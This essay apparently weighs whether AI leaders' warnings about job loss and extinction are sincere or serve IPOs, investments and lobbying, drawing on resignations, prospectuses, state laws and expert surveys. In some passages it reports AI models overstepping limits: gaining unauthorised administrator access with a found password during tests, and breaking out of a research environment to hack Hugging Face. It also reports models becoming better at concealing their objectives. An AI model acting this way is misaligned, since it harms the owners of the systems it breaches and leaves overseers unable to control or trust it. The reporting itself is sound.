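Amodei also softened his position that month. He argued that if AI takes over 90 percent of a job, people move to the remaining 10 percent, which expands to fill their time. He was relying on the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found more uses for cheaper power. If AI takes over 90 percent of a lawyer's work, she can spend all her time on the rest and handle ten times as many cases. If lower prices attract ten times as many cases, every lawyer keeps her job, but if they attract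 only five times as many, half the lawyers lose theirs. The argument no longer applies if AI learns to do the remaining 10 percent too.

In June Amodei warned again, saying that significant and enduring job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He called for government responses, including wage insurance and basic income.

On 1 June Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, which gave it the option of an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. OpenAI announced a similar filing at about the same time. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* said the two men had changed their tone "just in time for billion-dollar IPOs". Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* made the same connection but also mentioned growing public hostility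 to AI.

By then, hostility to AI had become dangerous. In April a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's house, and police found a manifesto in which he warned of human extinction. Angelo (2026) reports in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better* that after the attack, OpenAI's head of public affairs, Chris Lehane, called some of the talk about AI "not necessarily responsible" and wanted the industry to explain how people would benefit. In a recent poll, 46 percent of American voters had viewed AI negatively and 26 percent positively. Lehane spoke about a month before Altman and Amodei softened their forecasts.

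The leaders may also have been responding in good faith to the labour data, which so far showed little sign of mass job loss. All three explanations fit what Altman and Amodei said in May, but they fit the other statements less well.

| Statement | Little job loss in the data | Coming share sale | Public hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman says he was wrong, May 2026 | Fits, and is the reason he gives | Fits if investors want calm | Fits |
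| Amodei talks of higher productivity, May | Fits | Fits if investors want calm | Fits |
| Olah warns of large-scale displacement, May | Fits poorly | Fits only if investors like alarm | Fits poorly |
| Amodei warns of lasting job loss, June | Fits poorly, as the data had barely changed | Fits only if investors like alarm | Fits poorly |

Critics who say that Amodei softened his warnings to please investors have to explain why he stopped in June, just as Anthropic filed its papers, while those who say that alarm attracts investors have to explain why he softened them in May. Neither group can use the share sale to explain both months without changing its theory. But labour data can't explain June either, so Amodei's defenders can't simply say that he follows the evidence on employment.

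Amodei may not have changed his mind. He could believe that AI will make workers more productive while it does most of a job, and will replace them once it does the whole job. He would then sound cheerful about the first stage and gloomy about the second. His original forecast also ran for up to five years, so a quiet first year didn't refute it. If his view stayed the same, the share sale may have influenced which stage he talked about in May, which would be a milder fault than inventing a forecast.

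Anthropic's public statements also varied. In July its head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had so far had no significant impact on the American labour market and that he didn't expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. It is hard to explain his statement as part of an effort to sell shares through fear of job loss, or Amodei's remarks in June as part of an effort to calm investors.

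Both companies also talked more in June about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human help. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* reports that Anthropic considered this plausible and warned of losing control, while OpenAI predicted it would happen by March 2028 and treated it as a goal. Both suggested the world might need a way to slow all AI developers down. Gary Marcus dismissed this as "pre-IPO marketing, in an effort to address public backlash". Unlike most critics who call the warnings marketing, Marcus thinks the companies were trying to reassure a frightened public.

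### What Anthropic told investors

According to Ortutay, Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the whole internet. He has also put his p(doom) at 10 to 25 percent. If such warnings help sell shares, a prospectus would be an obvious place to repeat them.

Anthropic's October prospectus does contain alarming passages. According to Nolan, it acknowledges that people worry about existential risk even "within our organization". It also warns that because Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to keep it under control. The prospectus says the models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic's ability to measure how well it has aligned them "may decline as a result". It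 adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

Mills found more concrete admissions by Anthropic, including that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also admitted that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures, and that its success depended on having the best models.

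In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary technical ones. He thought this was because Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission but also wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company. He also inferred from the filing that Anthropic would adopt most of Amodei's proposed slowdown only if the whole industry did, and that its business plan relies on recursive self-improvement. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about risks to anyone but investors, and called for a second prospectus to cover those other risks.

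Other companies also list their risks at length, as Anthropic does. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and isn't known for warning of catastrophe, used 50,400 words for its risk factors, according to figures Mills published.

If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's leaders sound more worried in essays and interviews than in the company's prospectus. Lawyers make every prospectus sound cautious and conditional, and would have done so however frightened Amodei was, so the difference doesn't show that the leaders exaggerate for the public, as a critic might claim. The difference is harder to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic talks about extinction to attract investors, since it seems to have toned the subject down for them.

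It also worried about frightening people. In August, according to Gizmodo, CNBC reported that the prospectus would describe public hostility to AI and data centres as a key risk. A company about to sell shares has a financial reason to care whether the public hates it, so the share sale and the hostility are hard to separate as explanations for the softer language.

The warnings didn't deter investors. Anthropic began trading on 19 November as a $1.5 trillion company, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that it raised a record $81.3 billion. Investors may have bought shares because of the warnings, or because Anthropic's revenue was growing fast.

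### OpenAI's delay and its proposal for limits

OpenAI didn't list its shares in 2026. Altman gave safety as the reason on 12 September, Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) reported in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*. He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. Also on 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown, a call Musk also backed, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

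The critics have better evidence than usual here. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported on 29 June that OpenAI was considering the same delay because Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. So OpenAI seems to have had a commercial reason for the delay more than two months before Altman gave a safety reason. He may well have had both, since much had happened in September to alarm him. But the delay is weak evidence of his sincerity, because it suited the company anyway.

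On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

The next day EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI was having trouble raising money. In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it had hoped, and it now wanted no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. A company in this position might try to impress investors with the power of its technology. If Altman's warnings in September were meant to do this, they had little success,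 though investors were also worried about an AI bubble.

OpenAI had also proposed limits on AI development before its money troubles. In 2023 it suggested an international authority, modelled on the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, that could restrict how fast AI capabilities grow. In June 2026 it suggested a body that could slow development if necessary. OpenAI made much the same request in three quite different financial situations, so it is hard to explain the request by any one of them.

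Altman seems to have changed his mind about whether anyone can hold AI back. When he told Musk in 2015 that this was almost certainly impossible, Google was ahead, and the belief gave him a reason to start his own laboratory. Now OpenAI is among the leaders, and a limit on capability would restrict it before most of its competitors. Proposing such a limit goes against its commercial interest only if the other companies agree to it.

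## What the warners gave up, invested in and lobbied for

Quitting a job or forfeiting shares brings an immediate loss, whereas proposed limits may never take effect. People who didn't believe their own warnings would have less reason to accept that loss, so listeners should give more weight to a warning from someone who loses by giving it than to one from someone with nothing at stake.

A sacrifice is evidence that someone is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return on 22 October. An AI researcher who gives up a fortune is probably not exaggerating for gain, but motivated reasoning or like-minded friends could still have misled her.

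### Three resignations

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, to speak freely about the risks of AI. He said he used to think general AI was decades away but had changed his mind, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. He gave up a salary, but that is weak evidence of his sincerity, because he had sold a company to Google for $44 million ten years earlier and said he was also getting too old for technical work. Stronger evidence is that he had no product to sell and was casting doubt on his own life's work, part of which he said he regretted.

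Daniel Kokotajlo risked a much larger share of his wealth. He worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. Departing staff who wouldn't sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, even though his shares were worth about $1.7 million, which he put at roughly 85 percent of his family's wealth. After journalists reported the agreements that May, OpenAI dropped the threat, and he kept the shares. His refusal is still evidence of sincerity, because he had no way of knowing that OpenAI would back down. His later work involves less sacrifice, because he now runs a non-profit that publishes AI forecasts and would get less attention if they were dull.

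Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

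Coxon had not yet earned any equity at Anthropic when he left, although headlines said he gave it up. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had worked there for four months and that shares vest, or become the employee's to keep, only after six. His first shares would have vested in early November, about two weeks before Anthropic went public. The company's value rose from $965 billion in a funding round in May, around the time he joined, to about $1.76 trillion by the end of its first day of trading. It then fell back towards $1 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. So he gave up something valuable, though less than a colleague would lose by handing back years of vested shares. His larger loss may be future pay, since he said he was leaving the industry.

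Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true of Anthropic, but he still owns shares in OpenAI. His posts could have made him money if critics are right that frightening people raises the value of AI companies. If fear lowers their value instead, the posts could have reduced what his OpenAI shares are worth, on top of what he gave up at Anthropic.

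He also became famous. His posts reached more than 100 million people, and by November he was speaking at Stanford University, as Grayson (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*. But he is unlikely to have counted on this. Lichtenberg notes that when Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 over a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, about 1 million people saw his warning that "the world is in peril".

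Other departures turned out to be good career moves. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI the same month, founded a company that investors valued at $32 billion less than a year later. Anthropic began when seven OpenAI employees left, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, and the company has made its founders billionaires. They took a risk in 2021 without knowing how it would end, but founding Anthropic can't now be counted as a pure sacrifice.

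### Hubinger's reply and the charge of marketing

Anthropic's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, publicly answered Coxon within a day. According to Stanciuc, he wrote "Jacob is correct" and added that he and his colleagues sincerely think AI could wipe out humanity. He put that chance at above 10 percent over the next ten years. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

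Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up less by speaking than Coxon did. His statement was still awkward, because his team is responsible for finding that plan. A manager who admits that his project is behind may be hoping for a bigger budget, but managers seldom admit this publicly while their employer is preparing to sell shares.

His colleague Samuel Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Marks evidently meant this as a reason to take the fear seriously, because senior staff know the most. But they also tend to own the most shares and to have spent the longest time among people who share their worries, so the pattern fits three of the rival explanations equally well.

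According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing" weeks before a listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios also reports that Sam Altman, who gives similar warnings, has accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Coxon had expected this accusation and denied it in his original posts.

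Anthropic seems unlikely to have planned an episode in which Coxon said the company was behaving irresponsibly and Hubinger said it didn't know how to make its future products safe. David Sacks, then chair of the president's science and technology council, demanded a pause in the share sale until someone had investigated, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Anthropic's spokesperson offered reporters the ordinary reassurance that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. On the day of the listing, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters.

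There is also no sign that the episode raised Anthropic's valuation. By November the company was aiming for at most $1.4 trillion, well below the $2 trillion that people had talked about in September. AI shares in general had fallen by then, so the lower figure may have had nothing to do with Coxon.

Anthropic did use the episode to its advantage afterwards. Within days, Dario Amodei said he mostly agreed with Coxon and published his call for the industry to slow down. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) remarks that the call was also a plan to keep building. But a company can benefit from an embarrassment without having staged it, and the evidence that Anthropic staged this one is poor.

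The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon feared AI long before he worked at either laboratory, and that a network of effective altruists helped him time and spread his message. Goertzel accepts that the fear is "heartfelt". If he is right about the history, Coxon's job didn't cause his alarm, so the alarm is less useful as testimony about what he saw there. It would also be hard to attribute the alarm to his shares.

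### What the companies gave up

Companies have made some sacrifices too. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Losing two weeks matters in a close race, but a company whose software has just broken into another company's computers has legal reasons to pause, whatever its leaders think about extinction.

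Anthropic lost government work by refusing to drop its limits on military uses of its models, including mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work elsewhere. The contract at the centre of the dispute was worth up to $200 million, about 0.3 percent of the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was bringing in by August, though the company also risked losing other customers who work for the government. This suggests that Anthropic will accept some financial loss for its principles. But the dispute was over what people might do with AI, so it is weak evidence of whether the company's leaders fear losing control of AI.

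Blakeley (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO and the Danger to All of Us* that Amodei was reportedly set to sell about $250 million of shares when Anthropic went public. He and his co-founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. If they honor the pledge, money is a weaker motive for them than their shareholdings suggest, but they would still keep a fifth of several billion dollars and gain influence by giving away the rest.

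### Investors who fear what they buy

In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Four months later he announced his own AI company, xAI, which he had registered in Nevada about two weeks before the letter came out.

The philosopher Émile P. Torres collects cases like this in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* and argues that nobody has done more to speed up AI than the people who say it may kill everyone. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, considers AI the biggest danger of the century and helped found the institute that published the pause letter. He also invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first big funding round, of $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose money built Open Philanthropy, was another early investor in Anthropic. Even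 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide ban, accidentally helped start the race. In 2010 Demis Hassabis spoke at a conference Yudkowsky had co-founded, then went to the investor Peter Thiel's house and secured $1.85 million for DeepMind.

Torres asks why people so afraid of the AI race have joined it, and plausibly answers that they expect somebody to build the technology anyway and trust themselves to do it more safely than others would. That belief may be conceited or mistaken, but people who hold it can fear AI and fund it without contradiction.

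People can also own AI shares and warn about AI without contradicting themselves. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI kills everyone and an 80 percent chance that her AI shares triple in value. The shares are still a good buy for her, because if everyone dies she will be no worse off for having bought them. A clerk who expects AI to take his job might buy AI shares as insurance. So buying the shares shows that someone expects AI to become powerful and profitable, but gives almost no information about whether they also expect a catastrophe.

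Leopold Aschenbrenner built a business on his forecast. After OpenAI fired him in April 2024, he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AI as capable as an expert researcher was likely by 2027 and that the United States was unprepared. At about the same time, he founded an investment fund of the same name. By mid-2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, mostly in companies that would profit from demand for chips, data centres and electricity. It had gained 47 percent in six months.

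An investor may make a forecast to serve his investment, or he may have invested because he already believed the forecast. If the forecast serves the investment, he should start making it, or make it more forcefully, after he invests, and he should favour policies that raise the value of his holdings. If he believed it first, the forecast should come before the investment, and he will sometimes support policies that would lose him money.

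| Investor | Which came first | Would the policies he supports help his holdings? |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | Warned publicly from 2014, nine years before xAI | The 2023 pause would have let xAI catch up; a Californian safety bill he backed in 2024 would have bound it |
| Tallinn | Yudkowsky's writing persuaded him before he invested in DeepMind in 2011 | A pause or ban would hurt them |
| Aschenbrenner | Wrote about the danger in 2023, a year before the fund | Mostly yes, since he wants a huge American build-out of chips and power |

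The order of events favours the second reading for all three men. Musk's pause letter still looks self-serving, because it asked others to stop at a level his company hadn't reached. He later said he would have liked a pause but thought it unrealistic, which he could also have said if he had never intended to pause. Aschenbrenner's essay was both a forecast and an effective advertisement for the fund. He could profit as soon as other investors believed him, whether or not he was right about 2027.

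Owning the shares could still affect what these men believe now. An investor in Anthropic has no obvious reason to exaggerate the chance that AI kills everyone, but he does have a reason to think that careful companies should keep building it. So I expect such a stake to bias people's views about who should develop AI more than about whether it is dangerous.

The same applies to the organisations they fund. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supports Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped investigate OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and runs on a $36 million grant. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier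 AI valuations". Moskovitz has moved his Anthropic shares into a non-profit so that he won't profit personally, but the charities he funds would still be better off if Anthropic did well.

A safety researcher who hopes for some of this money has a motive to keep attention on the subject and to go easy on Anthropic. Some criticize the company anyway. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". He said so in the month that Anthropic went public, when researchers had the most money to gain by flattering it.

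### Three state laws

Lobbying is a better test of regulatory capture than speeches, because a company that warns to get favourable rules should support those rules when a legislature is about to pass them. American states have offered three good opportunities to apply this test.

California's SB 1047 was the strictest. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic dangers and keep the ability to shut them down, and they could have been sued if their carelessness led to mass deaths or comparable damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed the milder SB 53, which mainly sets transparency requirements. New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after weakening it.

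| Company | Leaders on extinction | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 statement | Opposed | Lobbied against it | Welcomed the final version |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed | Asked for changes, then said benefits probably outweighed costs | Endorsed | Worried that an early version was too broad; welcomed the final one |
| Google | Hassabis signed | Opposed | Left opposition mainly to trade groups | Took no prominent position |
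| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg dismissed the fear | Opposed | Lobbied against it | An industry alliance it co-founded called the bill unworkable |

OpenAI and Google don't behave as the capture theory predicts. SB 1047 exempted start-ups that couldn't spend $100 million on a model, but OpenAI and Google could best afford to comply of all the companies it covered, so their leaders should have welcomed it if they had signed the extinction statement to get such a law. Instead, OpenAI told California that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent away, and that safety rules were a matter for the federal government.

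OpenAI opposed SB 1047 even though Altman had asked the Senate for federal licences the year before. The simpler explanation is that OpenAI likes regulation in general more than it likes specific bills, though it may have been holding out for a better deal. Its warnings may still be sincere. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, and Kokotajlo publicly criticised OpenAI for opposing it.

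Meta's leaders say the danger is exaggerated and, consistent with that, oppose laws meant to reduce it. They would say and do the same if they only wanted to avoid the cost of complying.

Anthropic is the hardest to classify. Sacks and the investor Gavin Baker attacked it again in August 2026, and Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Its record on exemptions for small developers supports him. So does its call in June, reported in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced development. Kahn, who mostly sides with Amodei, concedes that large firms can bear regulation more easily, but notes that San Francisco regulates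 its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000.

Other parts of Anthropic's record are less flattering. Before it became more favorable to SB 1047, it asked California to remove the bill's power to punish developers for weak precautions before any harm had occurred. In 2026 a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted was leaked. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and would have overridden so much state law that it was "not clearly superior to passing nothing". A company that writes a law to replace stricter or more varied ones is shaping regulation to suit itself. But lighter rules would also suit OpenAI, Google and Meta, so the draft is poor evidence for the more specific charge that Anthropic uses fear to hold back its rivals.

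### Money for elections

The biggest political spenders want fewer state rules. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes most state regulation of AI and wants a single national framework, raised about $125 million in 2025. Much of it came from Marc Andreessen's investment firm and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave about $25 million. Meta planned in early 2026 to spend $65 million on state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million that February to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The Leading the Future and Meta sums, both for lighter regulation, total more than nine times Anthropic's donation, although other donors support safeguards too.

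Even if the industry is trying to capture regulation, most of its money is going into preventing rules, and most of the people paying for this don't warn about extinction. Brockman is the exception. He backed OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international authority and its 2026 proposal for limits on AI, but between the two he helped pay for a campaign against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Brockman can say that he wants national or international rules instead of fifty different state ones, but the international authority doesn't exist, so his money has so far worked against state laws, the only rules available.

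His own employees disagreed with him. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that the top donors among OpenAI's staff gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him. Anthropic's staff gave to the same side as their chief executive, which could reflect conviction, loyalty or an interest in the company's success. Loyalty to their boss doesn't explain the OpenAI staff's donations, and many of them own shares in OpenAI, which Bores wants to regulate.

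## Surveys of experts with and without a stake

Few AI researchers resign in protest, donate to candidates or talk to reporters, but thousands have answered surveys. If a stake in AI companies makes people exaggerate the danger or convince themselves of it, staff at those companies should forecast worse outcomes than equally knowledgeable people who work elsewhere.

### Job loss

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters (people with a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts) and members of the public how AI would affect the American economy. They ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026.

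Their main measure of lost work was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. It was about 62 percent in early 2026. People who lose a job still count as participating until they stop looking for another. The rate therefore reflects lasting losses of work better than the unemployment rate does, although it also falls when people retire or become rich enough to stop working.

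Everyone gave an overall forecast and a second that assumed rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory. The table gives each group's median forecasts and its support for two policies. "AI experts" are 27 people from AI companies and 25 from American think tanks and similar organisations. Karger and colleagues combine these two groups in most of their results.

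| Group | People in the final sample | Participation in 2050 | Participation in 2050 if progress is rapid | Support for basic income | Support for a job guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 58.3% | 55% | 37.4% | 13.7% |
| AI experts | 52 | 60% | 54% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 58.2% | 54.6% | 39.5% | 28.9% |
| General public | 401 | 60% | 57.7% | 47.9% | 57.1% |

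AI experts expected slightly more people to be working in 2050 than economists did, but in the rapid-progress scenario they expected slightly fewer. The samples are too small for either difference to mean much. In the rapid scenario, the 95 percent confidence interval for the median ran from 50 to 59 percent in both groups.

The critics' case is strongest when comparing each group's forecasts for rapid and slow progress. The gap between the two roughly shows how much lost work the group would blame on AI. For economists the gap is 4.2 percentage points, or about 10 million people, roughly one in 14 of those who would otherwise be in the labour force. For AI experts it is nearly 6 points. If working near AI biases people towards predicting job loss, the bias here is at most modest.

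Dario Amodei's forecast that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent by 2030 looks extreme beside these answers. The typical AI expert in the survey gave only a 10 percent chance that unemployment would exceed 8.3 percent in 2030, or 10.8 percent assuming rapid progress. This gap is what one would expect if company heads exaggerate and their staff don't, but also if Amodei has seen something that most of the experts haven't, or reasons differently about the economy.

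AI experts differed more from economists about growth. If progress is rapid, they expected the economy to be growing by 5.3 percent a year by 2050, against the economists' 3.5 percent. They also expected workers to receive a smaller share of what the economy produces, 40 percent against 45, and unemployment of 8 percent against 6. These gaps might reflect a seller's bias, since people who make a product tend to expect a lot from it. But economists have their own professional habit of expecting new technology to spread slowly, as electricity and computers did. When AI company staff explained their productivity forecasts, they mentioned diminishing returns from AI more often than the economists or the policy researchers did, which would be odd if they were trying to promote it.

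Some of the gloomiest forecasts came from people with no obvious reason to promote AI. Ten superforecasters expected growth of at least 5 percent a year by 2030 if progress is rapid. Their median forecast for participation in 2050 was 30 percent, about half of today's rate. The other superforecasters who answered both questions expected 59 percent. Ten people are too few to generalize from, but their answers show that someone can forecast very large job losses without having an AI company to promote.

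In February 2026 a different panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answered a shorter version of the same questions. According to Karger and colleagues, its 54 economists also expected participation of 55 percent in 2050 if progress is rapid, while its 126 AI experts expected 52 percent. Its 51 computer scientists, whom the panel counts separately from AI company staff, expected 50 percent, and a quarter of them expected 30 percent or less. These forecasts fit a divide between technical people and economists better than one between people whom AI companies pay and everyone else.

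Laboratory staff see unreleased models and may know more about what AI will soon be able to do, but the economists in the survey disagreed mostly about how AI would affect participation. Disagreement over what a given level of AI would do to participation accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in their combined forecasts for 2050, compared with only 0.2 percent for disagreement over how fast AI will improve. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. If that is right, seeing next year's model would settle little of the argument about jobs. Karger and colleagues note that two people reading the same scenario may picture rather different AI systems, which would make the economics seem more disputed than it is.

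### Who finished an eight-hour survey

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, and 147 (about 3 percent) finished the survey. The researchers then dropped 26 who didn't meet their criteria. The survey took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour. To find AI company staff, the researchers drew about 2,200 names, including some duplicates, from leading laboratories and well-funded start-ups, and 30 people finished. An engineer at a leading laboratory has little reason to give up a working day for $800, so those who did may be unusually interested in the subject.

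The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues gave some answers more weight to correct for experience and location, which barely changed the results. The other groups were too small to reweight this way. About a third of the economists study AI for a living and would get more attention if it transformed the economy, so they have some stake in the question, though less than someone with shares in OpenAI.

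Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in what David Sacks calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex", paid for the survey, but the results were not alarming about jobs. Every group's overall forecast showed a gradual decline in labour force participation, much of which the economists attributed to an ageing population. Every group still forecast lower participation than the Congressional Budget Office, which advises American legislators and expects about 62 percent in the late 2040s. People who agree to spend a day thinking about AI and the economy may be more worried about it than those who decline.

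Of the four groups surveyed, AI experts gave the least support to a basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult citizen, financed by a 15 percent sales tax, so the answers don't suggest that people who work on AI are unusually keen on the idea. The groups disagreed much more about a job guarantee, which would offer a government job at $15 an hour or more to any adult who wants one. More than half of the public supported it, but only about one in seven economists did.

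Two other proposals would affect AI companies directly. Under the first, the government would spend about $120 billion a year on speeding up AI, much of it through contracts with companies. About 56 percent of economists supported this, compared with 35 percent of AI experts. The second would tax the electricity that large AI operations use. It was supported by 42 percent of AI experts and 31 percent of economists. On both proposals, the AI experts' views were less favorable to AI companies' finances than the economists' views were.

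This result doesn't show what the companies' staff think, however, because nearly half of the AI experts work elsewhere. The 35 percent who supported the spending were 18 of the 52 experts. Support among company staff could therefore be anywhere from none, if all 18 were policy researchers, to two-thirds, if all 18 worked for AI companies. The forecasts have the same problem. A think-tank researcher may depend on grants from people who fear AI, while an engineer may own shares in a company that builds it, and a single median for both can't show how either stake affects their forecasts.

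### Extinction and disempowerment

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). It was then the largest survey of AI researchers. They emailed about 20,000 people and offered each $50, and about 15 percent of those with working addresses answered. They kept the invitations vague about the subject to avoid disproportionately attracting people already worried about AI. Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks were among the respondents who agreed to be named.

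The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. The mean was 16 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. The question combines two outcomes, so a researcher who dismisses extinction but expects people to gradually lose control of their future could give the same answer as one who expects everyone to die.

Researchers in industry and in universities both had a median of 5 percent. This is the most direct evidence on whether company money produces fear of extinction, and it gives no sign that it does. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Both groups again gave a median of 5 percent to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Industry researchers were somewhat more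 hopeful about the rest, giving 30 percent to an outcome that was good on balance, compared with 25 percent among academics. If working in industry affected these researchers' views, it probably made them more favorable toward AI.

Amodei's p(doom), 10 to 25 percent, is above the median but not far from what many researchers think. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. His view of this risk is therefore much more widely shared among ordinary researchers than his unemployment forecast is among the AI experts who forecast unemployment. Evan Hubinger is further from the typical answer, because his figure of more than 10 percent covers only ten years, while the median researcher gave 5 percent over a hundred.

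The answers also varied with how much people had thought about the subject. The median was 9 percent among those who had thought a lot about the social effects of machines smarter than people, compared with 5 percent among those who had thought little about them. Believers in the warnings can say that people become more worried once they look into the arguments, while critics can say that worried people are the ones who think about the subject. Grace and colleagues accept that they can't tell which is right.

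Membership of a worried community such as effective altruism could also explain the difference, but it fits less well with the median of 10 percent among researchers who took their first degree in Asia, which was twice that of researchers from North America or Europe. Some of them may have since moved to California, but a mainly American and British movement seems unlikely to explain why they were more worried than the Americans and Europeans.

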